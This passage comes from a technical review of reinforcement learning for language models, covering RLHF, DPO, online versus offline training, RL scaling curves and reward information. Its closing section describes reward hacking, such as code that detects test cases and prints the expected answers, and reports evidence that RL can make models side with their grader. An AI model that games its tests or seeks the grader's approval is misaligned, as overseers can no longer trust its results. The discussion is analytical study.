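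So two of RL's most prominent supporters defend it as a way of generating data. Their argument differs from the substitution claim because it requires new data from the learner as it improves, not a fixed set of attempts.

AlphaZero is a precedent, since it surpassed human players without studying their games. But it learned by playing itself, and a game of chess or Go usually has a winner, so it got a useful signal even as a beginner. A language model facing a problem far beyond its ability can fail every time and get no such signal. Yue and colleagues add that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go player, so it needs its pretraining to find any reward at all, but that pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already knows. They suggest letting models interact with an environment over many turns, as Silver and Sutton also propose. The environment can supply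 information the model couldn't have produced itself, such as the result of an experiment.

In 2026 AI solved major open problems in mathematics, so AI systems as a whole can go beyond existing human knowledge. But these results don't show how much RL contributed, because the systems also relied on pretraining, a great deal of computation on each problem and often help from people. Isolating RL's contribution would require testing the same base model without RL, using the same tools and number of attempts.

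### What a ceiling would mean for each view

If the base model set a firm limit on what RL could teach, it would be wrong to claim that enough optimisation produces new abilities, which is the strong form of the policy-optimisation view. The weaker claim that the RL update is the best way to make a model reliable could still be true.

If RL could not teach what the base model could not already produce, the data-generation view would also be weaker. The substitution claim would still hold, since RFT draws on the same attempts and would have the same limit. But gwern's idea of training a better successor on each model's solved problems would work only for a while. Once a successor could reliably solve everything within the base model's reach, further attempts would add nothing new, and progress would have to come from better pretraining, a stronger teacher or information from outside the model.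 Silver and Sutton's hopes would then depend almost entirely on that outside information.

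## Does preference training need RL, or only fresh preference data?

Preference training doesn't seem to need a policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO. A simpler method, borrowed from classification, does about as well if the developer keeps sampling new outputs from the model and scoring them with a reward model. Training only on stored comparisons usually does worse, and researchers disagree about why.

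### The original recipe

RLHF, as developers first used it for chatbots, has four steps:

1. The developer runs SFT on example answers and keeps a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model.
2. The model writes two or more outputs for each prompt, and people choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices.
4. The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy.

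Step 3 usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If people prefer one output to another 75% of the time, the gap is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

The recipe generates data in two places. In step 2 the model writes outputs for people to compare. Lambert puts the cost of human preference data at $1 to $10 or more per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgement by another AI model. In step 4 the policy writes outputs that only the reward model scores. "Fresh preference data" usually means these step 4 outputs, which are new text but add no new information about what people like. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024)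 therefore classes this kind of training as a form of offline RL, even though the policy keeps writing new text.

### The target set by the KL penalty

For each prompt, step 4 maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

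$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

We can check this by solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with output A 80% of the time and output B 20% of the time, and people prefer B in 75% of comparisons. Set A's reward to 0 and B's to $\log 3$.

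| $\beta$ | B's multiplier | Best policy's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | over 99.99% |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always write B, even though a quarter of people prefer A. A weak penalty is also risky, because the exponential magnifies the reward model's errors. Overrating a bad output by 1 multiplies its weight by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

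### Training on stored comparisons

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same formula in reverse. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. So a policy can serve as its own reward model. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant, because both outputs answer the same prompt. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the DPO loss is

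$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the policy writes B 69% of the time. B's probability is then 3.46 times its reference value and A's is 0.385 times, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 9. Half of $\log 9$ is $\log 3$, which gives a predicted preference for B of 75%, matching how often people chose it. DPO reaches the RLHF target without a separate reward model or sampling.

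That works because the comparisons cover every output in the example. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which they don't. The reference model produces each of two outputs half the time and never produces a third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first output beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two outputs, so a policy that produces the first output 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and never the second minimises it. The KL penalty in RLHF rules this policy out because the reference model never produces the third output.

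### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can get close to the same target without training the policy by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the example, it returns B unless all n outputs are A, so the chance of B is $1 - 0.8^n$. This is 67% for n = 5, close to the 69% target for $\beta = 0.5$, and 89% for n = 10, so raising n has a similar effect to lowering $\beta$. The match is only approximate when there are many possible outputs, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size.

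The drawback of best-of-n is that the model must generate n outputs for every answer. To avoid this, the developer can run SFT on the winning outputs, which is RFT with a reward model in place of the verifier. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that trains the model directly towards the KL-penalised target. Zhang and Zhang prove that, if the data cover enough of the possible outputs, one output from the trained model earns at least the best-of-n reward of the model that generated the data, minus some error terms.

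### The first comparisons

By 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the companies behind the best-known chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on dialogue and programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, they generated 1,000 programs per problem with a 34-billion-parameter model and submitted ten. The model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. After iterative DPO, which collects new outputs between rounds of training, it solved 3.2%.

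Tuning mattered just as much in these results as the choice of algorithm, which seems to matter a great deal. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, PPO in its basic form lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. Xu and colleagues describe no similar tuning for DPO. On APPS, they also gave iterative DPO a stored solution whenever the model's own attempts all failed, so the model didn't generate all of its own training data.

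Tajwar and colleagues tried to separate the effects of two things that PPO does and SFT doesn't: sampling from the current policy, and lowering the probability of bad outputs. Each helped, and combining them helped more. Neither was necessary when the reference model already gave the best outputs a high probability, and SFT on stored good outputs could then be enough.

### Same algorithm, fresher data

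Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model wrote new outputs. In offline training, the model wrote all its outputs before the first update, while in online training it wrote new ones for every update. They also tested intermediate settings, in which they replaced the model that wrote the outputs with the latest trained version every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

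In the chat experiments, a reward model scored several answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and DPO trained on the best and worst answers. In the mathematics experiments, a verifier checked several attempts at each problem, and DPO trained on one correct and one wrong attempt. Like GRPO, this method skips problems on which the attempts were all correct or all wrong.

The table also includes GRPO with fresh outputs at every update. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4o judged the answers on both chat benchmarks.

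| Training | New outputs | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Once | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

DPO and GRPO performed about equally well when their data was equally fresh. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. All the methods used the same scoring, so better judgements can't explain the difference.

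Training didn't need fresh outputs at every update. In mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates worked just as well, so a developer can generate outputs in large parallel batches. On chat, training was unstable at that interval with the settings the researchers used.

Repetition may explain part of the larger gap on chat. The chat set had 1,000 prompts, and one pass through them took 32 updates. Training lasted 1,500 updates, so a full offline run went over the same comparisons about 47 times. The mathematics set had more than 250,000 problems. Choosing the best checkpoint from each run would have limited the harm from repetition but probably not removed it.

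Lanchantin and colleagues tried changing the loss by pairing every correct attempt with every wrong one, by adding an SFT term, and by combining the DPO and GRPO losses. None of these changes made a substantial difference. But they tested only one starting model, and they didn't run GRPO on stale data, so the experiment doesn't show whether stale data would have worsened GRPO's results as much as DPO's.

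### Replaying an online run

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether a fresh copy of a model learns as much from the saved outputs of an online run as the original learned during the run. Instead of human judges, a model with 11 billion parameters labelled the stored comparisons and later graded the finished policies. The policies, most of which had 770 million parameters, were trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO.

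Online training beat offline training on four datasets, even though the researchers had tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. They saved every comparison from the online run. Training a new copy of the model on these comparisons in their original order repeats the online run, because the starting point and every batch are the same. Shuffling the comparisons slightly did no harm, but after a thorough shuffle they worked little better than the ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets.

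So the order of the data mattered as well as its content, which counts against the simplest version of the view that RL is mainly a way of generating data. But the result depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better output of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. A likely reason is that IPO also lowers the probability of the worse output, and lowering probabilities works badly on stale data, as it does with policy gradients.

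Better outputs didn't make offline training work well either. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much stronger than the starting model, but the result was barely better than the starting model. Offline training worked better on pairs in which the starting model had written at least one output.

Developers who can't afford online training can still follow that lesson. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained with offline DPO because running RL on long web searches is expensive. Its developers sampled attempts from the agent's own SFT version and paired the two best with the two worst on each task, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

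### When freshness matters less

Fresh outputs can help DPO but make SFT worse. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tests both methods on image generators. Averaged over five measures, online DPO, which uses fresh outputs, beat the original model in 75% of comparisons, while offline DPO beat it in 65%. SFT did better with stored images because they were generally better than the ones the model made quickly during training. The quality of each example matters more in SFT because the model is trained to copy it. DPO uses the difference between two outputs, so it can work with a pair of mediocre ones.

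The gap may also shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training models to judge code. Online GRPO led offline DPO by 23.3 points with 1.5-billion-parameter models and by 6.7 points with 14-billion-parameter models. Part of the small models' gap came from DPO runs that broke down and produced verdicts the scoring program couldn't read. The two methods also differ in both algorithm and data freshness, so the comparison can't show which caused the rest of the gap.

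Zhang and Zhang's results suggest that some of the harm from stale data comes from the update. On mathematics problems, their method outperformed GRPO on a fixed dataset, and its performance held up as they made the data older. The method compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, adjusted for the KL penalty, instead of correcting for old data with probability ratios as GRPO does.

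### The reward model can go stale too

A reward model learns from the outputs that people compared in step 2. As the policy changes, its outputs resemble these less and less. Tang and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate during online training, which may be why the policies eventually got worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a small model to label preferences for a larger one, also warns that online training may disappoint unless the developer keeps updating the reward model.

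*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) directly tests how the source of a reward model's training data affects its performance. It used a 32-billion-parameter model to judge answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The judge worked best when trained on answers from that same policy, and did worse when trained on answers from a weaker or stronger model. Fresh data can therefore help in training the reward model as well as the policy.

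### Why would a reward model help at all?

It is unclear why a reward model should add anything to the comparisons it learned from, and Swamy and colleagues' first theorems make this puzzle precise. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy does in DPO, and both methods find their optimum, then RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions. Both look for the reward function that best fits the comparisons, and the RL step only turns that function into a policy.

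The theorem holds however few outputs the comparisons cover, and it is consistent with Xu and colleagues' example if the reference model gives the third output even a tiny probability. A reward model that scores the third output extremely high would then still fit the single comparison, and RL would produce the same bad policy. The theorem establishes that the two methods have the same solutions, but not which solution a real training run will find.

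Swamy and colleagues then trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For what they call online DPO, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The reward model had the policy's architecture except for the last layer, and learned from the same human comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

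| Training | 1.4B model (%) | 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, for two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The word "online" is misleading here, because the model wrote its summaries in one batch before training on them, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Swamy and colleagues measure the improvement from replacing stored human comparisons with the model's own scored outputs, while Lanchantin and colleagues measure the further improvement from updating those outputs during training.

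### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain this by what they call the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. RL then finds a policy whose summaries the judge scores highly.

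Another theorem states this more exactly for any set of simple reward functions. If the RL step finds the exact optimum for the reward function that best fits the comparisons, the resulting policy fits the comparisons best among all policies that are optimal for some reward function in the set. DPO has to choose among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward function, so it needs more data to choose well.

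Their experiments give the idea some support. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where the gap should disappear:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing so little should be about as simple as judging it. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
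- **Overlap with a hidden summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. A perfect judge would need to know the hidden text, and could then simply copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO.

Both results fit the explanation, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored comparisons cover a larger share of the two-word summaries. *The Importance of Online Data* uses this kind of coverage to analyse the difference between online and offline training. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the hidden summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

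The more recent self-judging experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* is consistent with this. The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, but it learned to do so only to a limited extent, and using it as the reward model didn't improve the policy. Without a reference answer, judging a solution to a hard problem may take nearly as much skill as solving it.

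Swamy and colleagues also argue that fresh outputs have no value in themselves, but their evidence for this is weaker. They nearly tripled the number of prompts used in online DPO and gained only about half a point. That shows that more outputs from the same model add little, but it doesn't test the effect of sampling again after the model has changed. In another test, the SFT model generated all the stored summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, online DPO starting from the SFT model scored 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the improved model scored 65.2%. Some of that last gain may come from extra training, but it looks much like a benefit from fresher outputs.

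The experiments mostly support the data-generation view, since every run used the same classification loss and only the data changed. Policy optimisation has a larger role in the proposed explanation, where the scored outputs are useful only for finding a policy that does well under the learned reward. The explanation also predicts that online training will have a larger advantage on tasks that need long plans, such as those software agents perform. Swamy and colleagues tested only summarisation, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, so this prediction remains open.

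## How much do the algorithm, the compute and the tasks each matter?

Once an RL method trains stably, its details usually matter less than the size of the model, the length of the attempts and the range of tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if RL is mainly a way of generating training data. But an unstable method can ruin a run however good the tasks are. The ranking is also approximate, because few experiments vary the algorithm and the tasks together.

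### A curve for RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, making 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the success rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. After roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, it followed an S-shaped curve:

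$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

For the researchers' recommended recipe, ScaleRL, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours and $B$ was 1.92. With these values, the formula gives 90% of the gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its gain at the halfway point, so the last 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 5%.

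The ceiling is specific to a model and a set of problems. The table shows how it changed when Khatri and colleagues altered one thing about ScaleRL.

| Change to ScaleRL | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8 attempts per problem, same total per update | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 32 attempts per problem, same total per update | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
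| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Ceilings from repeated runs can differ by about 0.02, so the second and third rows show little or no effect. The larger model exceeded the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

The effect of the algorithm depended on where the researchers started. They first modified a baseline resembling GRPO, and several changes seemed to raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision had the largest effect, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Changing the loss function also helped, as did removing problems once the model solved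 them at least 90% of the time. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, made little difference.

They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions had ceilings within 0.02 of one another, and they differed mainly in how fast they approached them. Several of the choices probably prevent the same instability, so removing one has little effect while the others remain.

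That is good evidence that the details of a sound recipe are interchangeable. But the study doesn't compare RL with RFT, because every version was a policy-gradient method. The algorithm also mattered a great deal when it failed. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its attempts were hitting the length limit, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

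### Do later studies agree?

A ceiling is hard to see in a short run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost equally well. By step 350, the model trained only on mathematics was still improving at the same rate per doubling, while the one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores better than coding or planning scores.

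*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) studied RL in two video games instead of language models. The researchers could predict performance at 100 times the compute if they ranked the trained players against one another instead of using raw scores. But in one game the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and they argue that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment.

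The number of attempts matters too, up to a point. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide up a fixed number of attempts. A total of 256,000, for example, allows 1,000 updates with 8 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 125 updates with 64 attempts at each. More updates worked better when the total was small, while more attempts per problem worked better when it was larger, up to 512 on fairly easy problems and fewer on hard ones. The extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable on the easy problems and uncovered rare successes on the hard ones.

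More attempts couldn't make up for a shortage of problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. Supervised learning also overfits when a developer keeps training on too few examples. More attempts also worked better at larger compute budgets with PPO and with CISPO, which was one of the loss functions that had done well for Khatri and colleagues. This supports the data-generation view, although Park and colleagues found that larger groups of attempts generally hurt performance on Countdown puzzles. They also found, in a single run per model, that replacing GRPO with PPO made correct answers more consistent but reduced pass@32, so an algorithm can change the kind of improvement as well as its size.

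*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most direct attempt to rank the factors, but its ranking is less convincing than it looks. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school mathematics and estimated that model size was worth about 50 percentage points, online instead of offline training about 9, and the choice of loss function about 1. None of the DPO variants tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model significantly beat DPO itself. But one of them, SimPO, did 11.5 points worse than DPO at that size and came first among the methods tested at 7 billion parameters, so the loss function can matter by more than a point. Li also didn't run online RL on the two largest models.

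The 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell from 31% to 5% after training with Li's version of CISPO, a method Khatri and colleagues had found unusually robust. Li describes the method somewhat differently, so the two studies may have tested different algorithms under one name, or one implementation may contain a bug. Either way, differences between implementations can be much larger than differences between well-run algorithms.

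### Where the compute goes

Generating attempts usually takes more time than training on them. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one. During an update, it can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together, which uses the hardware far more efficiently.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) gives timings for GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, first with ordinary answers and then with longer reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for two models in a short first stage of RL and a longer second one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the energy used to build Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family.

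| Training run | What the share measures | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour et al., ordinary answers | Time | 49% |
| Gholipour et al., long reasoning | Time | 58% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8B model, first stage | Time | 37% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8B model, second stage | Time | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B model, second stage | Time | 87% |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | GPUs | 80% |
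| Morrison and colleagues, 32B reasoning model | Energy for preference training and RL | 87% |

The higher shares come mostly from longer attempts. Olmo 3's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time.

Updates make up a larger share of the work when it is measured in arithmetic operations instead of time, because an update takes about three times as many operations per token as generation. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, found that their best small runs used about 72% of operations for updates when simple rules supplied the reward. The share fell to about 44% when a second model graded the reasoning, because the grading also took operations. They made only two attempts per problem, so larger runs may divide the work differently.

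Measured by time, then, an RL run is mostly a system for generating data. This limits how much a developer could save by replacing the policy-gradient update with SFT, though it doesn't show that the data is why RL works. If the SFT version also needs fresh attempts, it still has to do most of the same generation. The big savings come from reusing attempts or learning from a model that someone else has already trained.

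### Training on slightly old attempts

If the developer waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before updating the model, a few very long attempts can hold up the whole system. Many developers therefore let one copy of the model keep generating attempts while another copy trains, which makes the attempts slightly off-policy. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, describes work by Noukhovitch and others (2024) in which this made training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster with no loss of final performance.

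Khatri and colleagues let the trained copy get up to eight updates ahead of the sampling copies, and a limit of eight did as well as a limit of four. They sent new parameters to the sampling copies as soon as they were ready, even halfway through an attempt, so several versions of the model could each write part of one solution. Training this way reached the ceiling considerably faster than generating a large batch and training on it over eight updates. The paper is inconsistent about whether the method also raised the ceiling. In the abstract, they describe it as mainly improving efficiency, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that change the final result.

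RL evidently doesn't need strictly on-policy data. But a delay of eight updates is only about 0.1% of the longest run, which had 7,400 updates. The result is therefore weak evidence about a batch that stays fixed for a whole run, which worked badly in Chaudhry's experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues succeeded with new outputs every 100 updates, which suggests that the tolerable delay can be much longer than eight updates, at least for DPO on mathematics.

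*Off-Policy RL*, a set of notes from July 2025, shows why the sampler needs refreshing eventually. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. If it trains on reward-weighted samples from its original version, with no correction for their age, it ends up giving the better answer two-thirds of the time and stops there. Sampling again from the improved model raises this to four-fifths, and another round to eight-ninths. (With pass/fail rewards, one round would in theory be enough.)

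The probability ratios used in importance-weighted SFT would correct for the data's age, but developers have to limit them. When GRPO's clipping would make training ignore a token, CISPO caps the token's ratio and still trains on it. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) explains that the cap still biases the update, but that this approach works better with older data.

### How much can a pass-or-fail score convey?

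A pass-or-fail score conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It conveys less when the result is easy to guess in advance. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the score is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail verdict on one attempt supplies at most 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.14 bits at 2%. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so its verifier supplied at most about 5.3 million bits. That is about 0.66 megabytes, roughly the size of a novel stored as plain text.

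The attempt may be thousands of tokens long, but the model wrote it, so the text adds no outside information. (Agents are an exception, since their attempts can include search results or error messages.) The same limit applies to RFT, which is SFT on the model's own successes. It adjusts the probability of every token, but the only outside information is which attempts passed. This partly explains Millidge's puzzle about why SFT doesn't beat RL despite getting a signal from every token, since most of that signal isn't new information when the model wrote the tokens.

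A teacher model can supply far more information per attempt. It scores each token, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores. If each score conveyed a hundredth of a bit, the total would be 100 bits. This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a student model can copy an RL-trained teacher with far less compute than the original RL took.

A few bits can still change a model's behaviour greatly if they select between methods it can already use. Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of attempts and succeeds with it 20% of the time, and uses method B in the other 10% and succeeds 60% of the time. Overall, it succeeds 24% of the time. In 100 attempts, B should succeed about six times in ten and A about 18 times in 90, which is decent evidence that B is better. Those 100 scores convey at most 80 bits, but a model that switched to B would succeed 60% of the time wherever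 the same choice comes up.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has some direct evidence for this kind of selection. The researchers sorted the answers to 240 questions by strategy and found that RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three strategies, and all 16 answers from the RL-trained model used the same one of those three. About 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 had used. Many of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than new, since a strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

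By contrast, RL is a very inefficient way to teach arbitrary facts. A random ten-digit number contains only 33 bits, but a model that has to guess it, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, would need billions of attempts, while a single training example could contain the whole number.

### Environments as a form of training data

An RL environment consists of tasks, a way of scoring the model's attempts, and anything the model can act on, such as a web browser or a code repository. Developers can collect, buy or generate environments in bulk, as they can with text for pretraining. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 position paper, argues that environments are the next thing to scale, because more practice in one environment can't prepare an agent for different rules and tools.

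Unlike an ordinary dataset, an environment needn't contain any solutions, and it gives each model new experience as the model changes. But RFT can use the same environments as RL. If better environments improve results, that is evidence that data matters, without showing that the RL update can be replaced.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that each doubling in the number of environments brings a similar gain, but that the gains soon run out unless the environments are diverse. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 real contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of environment. The synthetic set gave a higher pass@10 on code and better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach.

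Variety doesn't always help much, though. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimisation task scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 53.0 for one trained on three kinds with more data for each. The paper describes diversity as more important than quantity, but this difference is too small to support that conclusion by itself. Splitting the training into several stages raised success on familiar tasks from 72.6% to 93.0%, but improved the score on unfamiliar ones by only 0.2 points.

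Difficulty affects how much compute training needs and what the model learns. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on logic problems whose proofs could be made longer or richer. Doubling the length of the proof roughly doubled the compute needed in the simplest logic and multiplied it by six in the richest. Training on the richer problems also transferred better to other reasoning tests. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on very hard problems made a model forget how to solve easier ones. Making half the problems easier mostly prevented this, though the model then did slightly worse on the hard ones.

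*SPADE* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that the choice and order of tasks matter at least as much as the algorithm. A robotics experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) is more useful because it varied both. Training on more scenes containing the same object, up to 16, raised success in new scenes by 36.5 points with one training method and 31 with another. Both methods initially did worse than the original policy on new objects, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. The tasks largely determined what the robot learned to handle, but the algorithm affected how much training hurt its performance on new objects.

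## Do the two views predict different motives in trained models?

The two views predict different motives only if the RL update gives a model something that SFT on the same attempts would not. So far there is little sign that it does. A reward favours some attempts over others whether the developer applies it through a policy gradient or a filter. There is fairly good evidence that RL can make a model side with whatever grades its work, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether SFT on the same attempts would have the same effect.

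Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Reward-seeking means choosing what to do according to what the grader is likely to reward. Either can happen without the other, since a model can hack out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker will do honest work if it expects the grader to reward that.

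### The argument that reward only selects

Many AI safety researchers once assumed that RL produces a model that wants reward, more or less by definition. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disagreed, and Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restated the case in simpler terms. It goes roughly like this:

1. In a policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that the training program uses to weight each attempt. The model doesn't normally receive it as an input.
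2. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded attempts.
3. That computation need not involve reward. A robot learning to put rubbish in a bin is probably processing information about rubbish and bins.
4. Many different goals can earn the same reward in training, and selecting for reward selects equally for all of them.
5. So the fact that a model earns a high reward is not enough to conclude that it wants reward.

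Ringer compares RL to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do. The breeder ends up with dogs that sit, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. Rewarding a dog with a biscuit for sitting, by contrast, works because the dog wants biscuits.

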